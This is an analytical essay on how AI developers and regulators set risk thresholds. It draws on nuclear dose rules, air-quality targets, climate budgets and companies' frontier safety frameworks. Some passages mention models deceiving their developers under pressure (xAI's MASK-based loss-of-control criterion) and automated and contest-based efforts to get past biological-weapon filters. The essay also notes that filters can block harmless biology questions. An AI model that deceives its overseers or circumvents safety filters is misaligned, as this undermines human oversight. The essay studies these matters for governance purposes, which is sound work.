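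Even the result for public access doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. The California figure applies to a single incident, whereas about $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes that are individually small. The total also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. The calculation is still a reasonable way to compare forms of release.

Leaving the numbers out does not remove the assumptions behind a threshold. A threshold for "significant" help to novices only makes sense given some belief about how many novices would try and how often they would fail without help. If the developer never writes that belief down, nobody can correct it. Writing down estimates does carry risks, since a precise-looking figure can make a guess seem more reliable than it is, and a developer can pick inputs to get the threshold it wants. These are good reasons not to let a calculation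 decide a release by itself, and the NRC likewise said its own figures should not become licensing requirements.

### How developers justify the thresholds they have

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and judged that the companies had set them ad hoc and with limited justification. They did not make a systematic count, but their examples support this reading. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's describe what a model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy.

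The difference mattered in April 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Anthropic could restrict its more capable model but was not required to.

The three companies describe the lower biology threshold in similar words, but Anthropic has doubts about its own wording. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons. It also said that many existing models would already provide "significant help" if the threshold for novel weapons were read literally. It thought this reading fit poorly with the risks it had in mind, and it expected to revise the text. Anthropic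 was right to say so publicly. If the policy had stated what increase in risk "significant" meant, staff could have judged the model against that increase and corrected the wording afterward.

Earlier critics made similar complaints, which Pistillo (2025) summarizes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*. Some wanted frameworks to set out the causal pathways from a capability to a catastrophe. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies define "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability, and that developers base their thresholds on those. Thresholds would then be easier to compare across companies, but they would also be one step further from the harm, so the link would need even more explanation.

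Anterola and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they proposed common minimum thresholds. Their lowest cyber threshold is any reliable sign that a model can complete the simulated network attack from start to finish. They justify it by noting that no model before 2026 had done this, and they say it would stand even if their harm figures changed. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months, which they chose by looking for common ground among the companies' existing thresholds. Both proposals would make companies easier to compare and audit. But neither comes from a tolerated level of risk, and a threshold built from what companies already accept will repeat any mistake those companies share.

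### Two convenient proxies

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, appeals to lawmakers because developers can calculate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the EU rules began to apply to developers in August 2025. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10^26 figure in its frontier AI law that September.

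Neither figure corresponds to a stated level of harm. The AI Act uses compute to approximate what a model can do, but the relationship between compute and capability changes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an example from image recognition, where the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware, which allows more developers to cross the threshold. The rest came from better methods, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations and so stay under it. If better methods halved the operations needed every year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models with 10^25 operations in a little more than three years. US officials had the same problem with supercomputer export limits, which they raised repeatedly in the 1990s.

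Training compute also doesn't include the computing power a model uses when it runs. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on the simulated network attack in which performance improved by up to 59% when testers let the models process 100 million tokens (units of text) instead of 10 million. Each model's training compute stayed the same.

Compute is still useful as a first filter because a regulator needs an easy way to decide which of many models deserve a closer look. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, lets a developer argue that a model above it does not, and provides for changes to the threshold as technology improves.

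xAI used a proxy for something more important. Its August 2025 framework addressed loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, with a limit on a benchmark called MASK. This test establishes what a model believes when asked neutrally, then puts it under pressure to state something else and counts how often it lies. xAI's criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, so a model that lied in 49 of 100 tests would have met it.

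xAI's framework made a score under 50% on a benchmark of lying under pressure the standard for accepting the risk of loss of control, but it stated no connection between the two. Honesty is relevant to that risk, because people have trouble overseeing a system that deceives them, and a high score would be worth investigating as a warning sign. But a derivation would have to explain how a given rate of lying under pressure translates into a chance of losing control, and why the line should be at 50%. It would also have to account for capability, because a weak model that lies constantly can't do much to escape control, while a very capable one might need to deceive its developer only once. The benchmark score doesn't distinguish these cases, and a developer can lower it by training the model on similar questions.

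### Publishing the derivation and its expiry conditions

A developer can guard against this by publishing the derivation beside the threshold. In the example above, the developer would state the tolerated increase of 1 in 10,000 a year and who chose it, the attack it considered, its estimates of the number of attackers and their chances of success, and how it expects to release the model. It would also explain why a certain test result indicates a doubling of those chances. Each estimate should have a range, so that readers can see whether the threshold holds at the pessimistic end. Some details of a biological attack would help attackers, so the developer could show those only to a regulator or an outside reviewer and publish the rest.

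It should also list the changes that would void the threshold. For the illustrative case, these could include:

- evidence that the number of likely attackers is well above 1,000
- a new tool from anyone that raises attackers' chances before the developer's model adds to them
- a wider form of release, or theft of the model, that puts it in more people's hands
- automation of a step that used to require laboratory skill

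The last of these is already a concern. Anterola and colleagues describe the practical barriers to biological attack as real but weakening, as AI systems begin to design experiments and guide people through laboratory work. They recommend treating those barriers as a time-limited assumption that someone has to monitor.

In its 1983 policy, the NRC included a limited version of such a clause, warning that the core-melt figure might need revision as knowledge of damaged reactors improved. In 1997 the commissioners approved a broader one. A plant that complies with the rules is presumed safe enough, but the NRC can require more if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard.

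Setting a date for the next review is a weaker protection than listing the conditions that would void the threshold. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends periodic reviews but reports that agencies often treat them as a box to check. The list gives staff something specific to look for, and a review starts when the facts change. During the review, the developer should not treat a model below the old threshold as cleared.

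A developer can still justify a loose threshold by choosing a low estimate of the number of attackers, and outsiders may be unable to prove the estimate wrong. But outsiders can ask what the estimate is based on and compare it with other developers' estimates. If the developer later changes it, they can also see how far the threshold should have moved.

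## Setting interim targets on the way to a distant goal

Governments and companies set interim targets because people can't work out from a goal decades away what to do this year, and because those who announced the goal will probably have left office by the time it falls due. The danger is that people plan only as far as the next target, or stop once they reach it. Air quality standards are a good first example because the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes its interim targets alongside the final goal.

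### Air quality standards that stop partway

The WHO (2021) halved its guideline for fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs, from an annual average of 10 micrograms per cubic meter to 5. It kept three interim targets for countries with dirtier air and turned the old guideline into a fourth. None of these figures is binding on any country. According to *WHO Air Quality Guidelines*, a summary by the Swedish environmental group AirClim, the guideline is the lowest exposure at which there is enough evidence of harm. The third column of the table uses the WHO's estimate that deaths rise by about 8% for every extra 10 micrograms.

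| WHO level | Annual average (micrograms per cubic meter) | Deaths, if there are 100 at the guideline | Some official limits at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First interim target | 35 | 124 | China, 2012 |
| Second interim target | 25 | 116 | European Union, for 2015; China, 2026 |
| Third interim target | 15 | 108 | United States, until 2012; South Africa, for 2030 |
| Fourth interim target | 10 | 104 | European Union, for 2030 |
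| Guideline | 5 | 100 | None of these four |

In 2012, China adopted the first interim target, 35, as its standard for most areas. The average across its larger cities fell below that around 2020, and the government lowered the standard to 25 in 2026. *China's 2026 revision of National Ambient Air Quality Standards* presents the new standard as a balance between health and feasibility, and gives India's standard as 40, above even the first interim target. The European Union required its members to reach 25 by 2015 and planned a second stage of 20 by 2020, as *Implementing the US air quality standard for PM2.5 worldwide* reports. In 2024, the EU adopted a limit of 10 for 2030.

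The interim level did not become permanent in China or Europe, and the air in both places got much cleaner. But the WHO attaches no dates to its interim targets, so a government that adopts one has to decide when to move to the next one, and China took 14 years. South Africa wrote the next step into its rules in advance. *Air quality standards for the concentration of particulate matter 2.5* lists the country's limit as 20 since 2016, with a limit of 15 due in 2030.

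Most countries have kept their standards well above the guidelines. *Time to harmonize national ambient air quality standards*, a 2017 survey, found 83 countries with a long-term standard for particles. Only six authorities had adopted the WHO's annual guideline of 20 for coarser particles, and most countries had chosen a figure between 40 and 50.

Researchers can also treat an interim target as the final goal. *PM2.5 Concentration Exposure over the Belt and Road Region* correctly explains that the interim targets are steps toward the guideline, not end points, but then classes every region whose exposure does not exceed the corresponding interim target as "non-risk". The WHO estimates that a population exactly at the first interim target has 24% more deaths than one at the guideline.

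### How climate targets justify delay

Many countries have promised net-zero emissions by about 2050, and they set nearer targets, often for 2030, to force an early start. A distant target written into law can outlast the government that set it, and a later government that wants to weaken it has to do so in public. But it also gives officials a reason to wait, because the result isn't due for decades. Whether they act or wait depends a lot on the interim targets.

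Interim emissions targets matter because warming depends on total emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year in 2020 and must reach zero in 2050. If it cuts steadily, it emits about 1,500 units over the thirty years. If it changes nothing until 2040 and then cuts steadily, it still meets the 2050 target but emits about 2,500. AI risk accumulates in a similar way, because a developer that installs a needed safeguard on the last permitted day has left the public exposed until then.

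Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered this problem in March 2021. A 2019 law required Germany to cut emissions to 55% below 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly limits until then, but included few details about later cuts. The judges compared the limits with an estimate of the carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, and found that the country would use up most of it by 2030. Later cuts would then have to be so abrupt that they threatened the freedom of young people.

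The court held the law partly unconstitutional because it lacked adequate rules for the years after 2030, though it didn't reject the 55% figure itself. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to supply the rules. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The judges had asked how much work the interim target left for later, which is a better test than whether Germany was on course to meet it.

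The United Kingdom limits total emissions over five-year periods, called carbon budgets, and normally sets each one about twelve years ahead. This makes it harder to postpone cuts, but a government can still meet a budget by luck. The UK emitted 384 million tonnes less than its second budget allowed, for 2013 to 2017, and 391 million tonnes less than its third. The law lets ministers carry a surplus forward, which raises the limit for the next period. The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, advised against doing so both times. In 2019 ministers nevertheless carried forward 88 million tonnes from the second budget, as a reserve in case the method of counting emissions changed. The committee attributed much of the third surplus to outside events such as the pandemic and the lasting effects of the 2008 financial crisis. A recession can reduce emissions without lasting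 improvements such as home insulation, so a country that uses such a surplus to emit more later ends up further behind on the way to net zero than it appears from its accounts.

Scotland had the opposite problem, an interim target it couldn't meet. In 2019 the committee recommended a 70% cut in emissions by 2030, but the Scottish Parliament chose 75%. By 2024 Scotland had missed eight of its last twelve annual targets, and the committee no longer considered the 2030 target credible. In April 2024 the Scottish government announced that it would drop that target but keep its goal of net zero by 2045. That November, Parliament replaced the annual and interim targets with five-year budgets, and in 2025 the committee recommended an average cut of 57% for 2026 to 2030. Ministers were right to admit that Scotland couldn't achieve the 75% cut, but keeping the 2045 date while allowing higher emissions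 before it leaves more of the work for later governments.

Companies can let an emissions target lapse with few consequences. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) traced 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 had missed their targets and 320, nearly a third, had stopped reporting on them. The other 633 met theirs, though the pandemic probably helped some of them. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and the study found no significant reaction from investors and no significant drop in environmental ratings. The companies had received better press and higher ratings when they announced the targets. If announcing a target earns praise and missing it brings no penalty, a company has little reason to choose a target it will work hard to meet.

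### When finishing a step reduces effort

Psychologists have tested how progress on one step affects work on the rest. In 2005 Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar asked dieters to mark on a scale how far they were from their ideal weight. Some got a scale that made the remaining distance look small, so they felt they had made good progress. When the researchers then offered everyone an apple or a chocolate bar, 85% of this group took the chocolate, compared with 58% of the others.

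A year later, Fishbach, Dhar and Ying Zhang studied people taking several steps toward a broad aim, such as eating well and exercising for their health. They varied whether people had succeeded at one step and how much they had the broader aim in mind, then measured their interest in the other steps. Success made people less interested in the other steps when they focused on the step itself, as if one step could substitute for another, but more interested when they had the broader aim in mind, apparently because they took success as a sign of their commitment.

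*Resting on Laurels* (On Amir and Dan Ariely, 2008) examines the effects of progress markers on the way to a goal. Markers helped people who were unsure how far they had come, but tended to hinder those who could already see their progress clearly, by giving them a natural place to relax and distracting them from the final goal.

These experiments measured individuals on short tasks or small choices, so they can't predict how much effort a company will lose after it meets a milestone. A company has budgets and managers to keep work going, but it also has many staff who see only their own step. The findings do support one easy precaution, which is to report the remaining distance to the overall goal whenever someone announces that a step is complete.

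### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Among AI developers, Anthropic offers the most detailed public example of interim targets. It introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, in the same policy revision in which it dropped its commitment to pause. The policy requires the company to maintain a list of "ambitious but achievable" safety goals, publish it with redactions, and report whether it meets the goals. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will "openly grade" its progress. It may change them, though it promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

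The table tracks the eight original goals up to October 19, 2026, using Anthropic's current Roadmap (2026) and its *Previous goals* archive (2026).

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed; Anthropic also lists the two follow-on projects as completed |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | April 1, 2026 | Completed; no follow-up goal |
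| Publish ambitious policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Completed; two new policy goals added |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's Constitution, the document describing how its models should behave | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
| Find ways past its filters better than outside testers can | January 1, 2027 | Completed |
| Investigate suspected attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open |
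| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyze them | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security broadly | July 1, 2027 | Open; two areas added |

The first two goals were to begin something and to write something. Anthropic had been highly confident of meeting both, and neither could reduce risk until someone acted on the results. For customer data, Anthropic had promised to follow the report with either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. It chose the announcement because it already had a major project under way and thought other internal processes would keep the project moving. They may, but the public no longer has a date by which to expect a result.

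The goal of beating outside testers led to much stronger evidence. Anthropic compared its automated system with people who had competed for rewards to get past its filters on biological weapons. It made 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The system won 23 and tied one, and it took one or two days, while the competitions had taken weeks or months.

But Anthropic set this goal partly to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers, and beating contest participants doesn't show that it can stay ahead of them. The goal also covered chemical weapons, while the reported comparison used only the biological filters. Anthropic removed the goal once it was complete and has not replaced it with a harder one of the same kind.

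The status label on one of Anthropic's moonshot projects doesn't show that part of the plan is missing. Anthropic planned to simulate working under extreme security, on isolated networks with matching physical protection. In May it postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on broader security improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical protection. The archive gives the status as "Completed", although according to the accompanying text Anthropic "broadly achieved the substantive components". Staff probably still learned more by attempting this than they would have from an easier goal.

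The goal Anthropic retired matters most. Anthropic had promised to thoroughly test its arguments about its models' alignment, and it acknowledges doing so less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the check found nothing existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable explanation for dropping a check, but Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after it was due and said it needed time to think about which alignment goals would be most effective.

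The Roadmap's only alignment goal with a deadline is a standing promise to publish changes to the Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The Roadmap still lists consistent alignment audits among the goals Anthropic expects to have achieved by then.

Outsiders can make these criticisms because Anthropic keeps the original wording, the dates and its own account of each result. None of the 320 companies that went silent about their emissions targets did this. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed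 goals. The outside review it commissions about once a year covers only whether it followed its procedures.

### Whether the goals lead to the recommendations

Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are the natural long-term goal for the Roadmap, but the policy connects the two only loosely. It places several Roadmap goals beside the recommendation for models that automate research. Williams and Freund see these goals as concrete near-term steps toward the recommendations, and think having them makes it easier to judge how realistic Anthropic's plans are.

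Anthropic doesn't state how far each interim goal would move it toward the final one. For models that automate research, it recommends security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Its own broad security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list. A reader can't tell whether that would bring the company most of the way to Level 4 or only a little closer.

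The new policy goals have a similar weakness. One is a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due on January 15, 2027. Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. Requiring an explanation is useful, but meeting the goal won't show that policymakers have anything new to work with.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, any plan that falls short of them is "by construction, insufficient". Mowshowitz adds that even the ambitious goals don't seem ambitious, given what automated research could lead to. The first point holds if the recommendations are correct, and it means that meeting every goal on the Roadmap would not show that the risk is acceptable. The goals can still be useful, because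 a partial improvement in security can stop some attackers.

### Should goals be achievable?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, defends achievable goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that a public goal works best as a "forcing function" that makes busy departments cooperate on work they would otherwise put off. His main example is Anthropic's defense against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, which required researchers to develop filters, engineers to build them into products, and other staff to handle complaints and exemption requests. He believes the company would not have protected against this misuse as well without a published goal that everyone knew its leaders supported.

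The next level of safeguards had the opposite effect. Anthropic had based it on what would keep risk low, and staff understood it to include protecting models from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky thought this couldn't be done in time without drastically slowing development. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline came late. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the relevant thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He compares choosing goals to running a race, where trying for a personal record produces a better time than trying for a world record.

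This is firsthand evidence, but it comes from the person most responsible for the change and covers only one company. Some of it also suggests that pursuing achievable goals can direct effort to the wrong work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's earlier push to protect its models from theft led it to neglect ordinary security work that would have helped against many threats. The company met a target but may have been less secure overall than if its staff had spread their effort more widely. Karnofsky therefore wants goals to be robustly beneficial as well as achievable.

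Not all critics defend the old goals. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the sharpest critics recalls telling Anthropic staff for years that security against state-backed hackers was out of reach. The critic says the staff's confidence misled other people, who made plans assuming that a leading developer could keep its models from being stolen. An impossible goal can therefore do harm outside the company long before the company fails to meet it.

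The problem with Karnofsky's position is that it lets what is achievable determine how ambitious the goals are. If managers choose goals by asking each team what it can do, they will get a list the teams can mostly complete, whether or not it is enough to address the danger. A high completion rate would show that the teams estimated their own capacity well. If the danger grows faster than that capacity, the company could meet every goal while falling further behind.

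Karnofsky replies that the industry-wide recommendations still describe what safety requires, so the company's own goals no longer have to. Separating the two is sensible, but only the achievable goals have dates. Staff will organize their work around those deadlines, none of which requires them to measure how far the company is from meeting the recommendations. Scotland's experience shows that a date alone can't make an unrealistic target work, but Anthropic could still set a date for measuring the gap, even where it can't promise to close it.

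A developer can keep achievable goals while making them less likely to replace the commitment. For each goal, it should name the recommendation the goal serves and say what would remain undone once the goal is met. It should also set the next step before the current one is due, as South Africa did for air quality and the German court required for emissions. If a goal is easier than expected, the developer shouldn't use that to justify a slower schedule elsewhere, which would be like carrying forward a surplus from a recession.

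For the contest with outside testers, such an entry could list the goal as met for biological weapons and untested for chemical ones. Next to that, it would give Anthropic's recommendation that, for models that help create novel weapons, even well-funded teams should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably. It would then set a date for testing the filters against the kind of attacker Anthropic has in mind at that threshold, a team with expert staff and a budget in the millions of dollars.

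## Deciding what is required below the threshold

Most duties in a frontier safety framework begin when a model reaches a capability threshold. If little is required before then, staff can come to treat the threshold as permission to release anything less capable. An American court faced a similar question in 1972, when the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over whether states with clean air could let pollution rise to the national limit.

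### Clean air below the national limit

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the EPA sets national standards for common pollutants, and each state writes a plan to meet them. Much of the country already had far cleaner air than the standards required, and the EPA had contradictory rules for those places. It stated that the standards did not permit significant deterioration of existing air, yet it accepted any state plan that kept pollution below them. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, believed it had no power to demand more.

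In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Pratt (1972) relied heavily on the Clean Air Act's stated purpose, to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, and barred the EPA from approving plans that let clean air get significantly dirtier. The Supreme Court split 4 to 4 a year later, which left the order in force (Environmental Law Reporter, *Fri v. Sierra Club*, 1973). Courts have often given the Clean Water Act's goals little weight, but here a purpose clause changed national policy, although the ruling only narrowly survived.

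The court had not defined "significant". The EPA tried to in 1974 by sorting clean areas into three classes, but the most permissive class still allowed pollution up to the national standards. In 1977 Congress wrote its own version into the Act. According to its purpose clause, reproduced on the federal online archive govinfo, the new part is meant to protect health "notwithstanding attainment and maintenance of all national ambient air quality standards". Congress also set increments, which limit how much pollution may rise above a local baseline.

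Suppose a rural county's air averages 10 micrograms of sulfur dioxide per cubic meter when the first large plant applies for a permit. The national standard in 1977 was 80. Most clean areas are in Class II, where the statute allows an increase of 20, so the county's ceiling is 30. A power plant that would add 15 can get a permit, which leaves 5 for everyone who comes later. A smelter that would add 8 then has to wait until someone else cuts at least 3. If the county had started at 70, the national standard would have limited the increase to 10. Large national parks are in Class I, where the total allowed increase is 2.

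An increment is itself a limit, and a company could treat it as permission to pollute right up to it. Congress therefore required each large new plant to install the best available pollution controls, even if its emissions would fit within the increment. Regulators decide case by case what counts as best, taking cost into account.

The system favors whichever company applies first and makes it harder to build industry in clean areas. The increments cover only sulfur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and particles, and regulators mostly use computer models to estimate how much of an allowance is left. Pollution already in the air before the first application generally counts as part of the baseline. Sulfur dioxide in American air has fallen by more than 90% since 1980, probably mostly because of the acid rain trading program and the move away from coal, so the trend doesn't show how much the increments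 helped.

For water, the EPA requires states to have a similar policy, called antidegradation. If a river is cleaner than fishing and swimming require, a state may let it get worse only after finding, with public participation, that the decline is necessary for important economic or social development in the area. The state may not allow any lasting decline in waters it has designated as outstanding. The rule for ordinary clean rivers has no fixed allowance to use up, but how well it protects them depends on how skeptically the state examines each request.

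### Keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable

Radiation regulators combine a limit with a general duty to reduce exposure below it. An American radiation worker may receive at most 5 rem a year, and a member of the public at most 0.1 rem from a licensed facility. Even below those limits, employers must keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, a duty known as ALARA. ALARA is binding, unlike a published health goal such as zero lead in drinking water.

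The duty follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Under this model, a worker who receives 4.9 rem is below the 5 rem limit but faces almost the same risk as one who reaches it.

Before a repair in a radioactive area, staff estimate the total dose and look for ways to reduce it. They might add shielding, rehearse the job, use remote tools or wait for the radioactivity to decay. They then compare the benefit of each measure with its cost. The American Institute of Physics gives $5,200 per person-rem avoided as an example of a test for reasonable cost. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. Suppose $20,000 of shielding would spare ten workers half a rem each. That is 5 person-rem, worth $26,000, so the plant should install it. If a second layer cost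 another $20,000 and spared the workers only one more person-rem in total, the plant could reasonably leave it out.

Critics of ALARA object that in practice people keep reducing doses beyond what is reasonable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in July 2026, argues that the test of reasonableness gradually gave way to an expectation that plants use every available means of reducing dose. Companies vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and their benchmarks are generally well above the NRC's figure.

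*Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026) includes an example from Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. A worker entering an area with airborne radioactivity might wear full protective gear and a respirator to keep the dose down. The gear slows the worker and can cause heat stress, which may do more harm than the extra dose would have. This is also goal substitution, because ALARA is supposed to protect workers and the staff are reducing the dosimeter reading instead.

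### What the agencies changed

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The Energy Department, which sets radiation rules for its own sites, acted first. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialed a memo rolling back ALARA on January 9, 2026. A week later, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*, a spokesperson denied that the department had removed or modified its ALARA standards "as of now". McDermott and the law firm Pillsbury have since reported that the department did drop ALARA, and Pillsbury adds that it adopted no direct replacement.

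The NRC's rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. The NRC rejected relying on limits alone because scientists have not established a dose below which cancer risk disappears. It cites an analysis concluding that such a dose, if it exists, is no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of what workers may receive in a year. It therefore proposes a "graded approach", with further thresholds below the limits. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives the examples of training workers at an expected 0.1 rem a year and monitoring their individual doses at 0.5 rem. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below that limit.

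These thresholds make it clearer what staff should do, but they also change the purpose of the work. The NRC defines the graded approach as a way to give reasonable assurance that doses stay within the limit, whereas under ALARA staff consider whether they could reasonably reduce a dose that is already legal.

The NRC also proposes to raise its constraint on radioactive releases to the air from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. Nuclear News reports that the NRC estimates this would raise the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people. A plant that exceeded the new level could ask for a higher one, up to the public limit of 0.1 rem, if it showed that corrective action wasn't worth the cost.

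The NRC's main defense is that employers will keep doses low anyway, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Existing radiation programs would comply with the new rule without changes, and the industry's trade association has told McDermott that plants will not let doses rise to the limits. The NRC also expects that companies designing new reactors could move faster if they knew exactly what was required. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the change, describes ALARA as an open-ended obligation that raises costs without measurable safety benefit.

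Several critics accept that ALARA needs a stopping point but think the NRC should write one. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that the duty already allows tradeoffs and that the NRC should improve it. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written by former EPA staff, asks why clearer guidance would not be enough. It calculates that the industry's expected savings of $9.5 million a year come to about $560 per license holder. It also notes that the NRC's draft analysis lists higher exposure of workers and the public under "benefits". Amir Bahadori, a radiation-protection specialist quoted in Nuclear News, thinks the savings could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses.

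Higley's objection to the limit itself is the most useful one for people who write thresholds. The international recommendation for workers is an average of 2 rem a year, but the NRC kept its limit at 5. One reason, McDermott reports, was that workers were already receiving less than 2, so a lower limit did not seem worth the cost. ALARA therefore helped justify the higher limit. If the NRC removes the ALARA duty, it loses that justification, and Higley suggests that the United States may then need to adopt the international figure.

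Nobody yet knows whether doses will rise. The industry is right that it has reasons of its own, besides ALARA, to keep them low. Comparing doses at Energy Department sites before and after January 2026 could provide some early evidence, if the department publishes them in enough detail.

### What AI frameworks require of less capable models

A model just below a capability threshold can be more dangerous than one above it. In the earlier example of a biological attack, the threshold was a doubling of attackers' chances, and the developer would tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A model that raises their chances by 90% stays below the threshold and adds 0.9 in 10,000. A model that triples their chances would add 2 in 10,000 without safeguards, but if the required safeguards prevent nine-tenths of that, it adds only 0.2 in 10,000, less than a quarter of the risk the weaker model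 adds.

The developers' frameworks differ a lot in what they require of the weaker model. The table leaves out protections that companies apply under other policies, such as general training to refuse harmful requests.

| Framework | What applies below the threshold for extra safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests with an alert level, and a response plan if a model reaches it |
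| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Baseline protections, called ASL-2, for every model, and new tests as models improved |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Regular risk reports that assess the overall level of risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests before major releases; no safeguards due until a model reaches High |
| Meta, February 2025 | A "moderate" level at which Meta may release the model, with protections suited to its test results and intended use |
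| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low and medium levels, with release under the company's ordinary rules for responsible AI |
| Magic, July 2024 | No full program of tests for dangerous abilities until a model scores 50% on a coding benchmark |

Google DeepMind's alert level is meant to give early warning that a model might reach the actual threshold before the next round of tests. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Magic's approach is the weakest in the table because a model could be poor at coding and still know a great deal about biology.

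OpenAI's December 2023 framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in each area. In April 2025 the company removed the lower two levels, explaining that they had not been operational in its work. This was a fair criticism of its own design, since OpenAI could release a model rated medium as freely as one rated low.

But the ratings gave outsiders a simple sign that a model was nearing the threshold. OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in September 2024, ten months before it first treated a model as High in biology. The company still publishes test results, but readers now have to work out how close a model is. OpenAI could have kept the Medium level and attached a duty to it, such as more frequent testing or a deadline for preparing the next safeguards.

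### The choices open to a drafter

The simplest choice is a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required new tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning level at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just under the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level. The EU's code of practice also requires a margin, to allow for uncertainty about the risk, the tests and the safeguards.

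A developer can also apply safeguards early when the tests are unclear. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before establishing that the model needed them. Early safeguards burden legitimate users, such as biologists whose harmless questions the filters block. Staff may also treat the warning level as the real threshold and become less careful when a model is just below it, much as people in the goal experiments relaxed when they reached a progress marker.

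A duty to reduce risk further wherever the burden is small would cover every model, however weak. Developers would struggle to know when to stop, because they have no accepted price for a unit of catastrophic risk comparable to $5,200 per person-rem. A framework could use a cruder rule, such as requiring any safeguard that adds less than 1% to running costs and blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, unless staff explain in writing why it isn't worth having. These numbers would be arbitrary and would favor safeguards whose burdens are easy to measure. But the history of ALARA suggests that a drafter should include a stopping rule from the start, before staff invent their own or opponents use its absence as a reason to abolish the duty.

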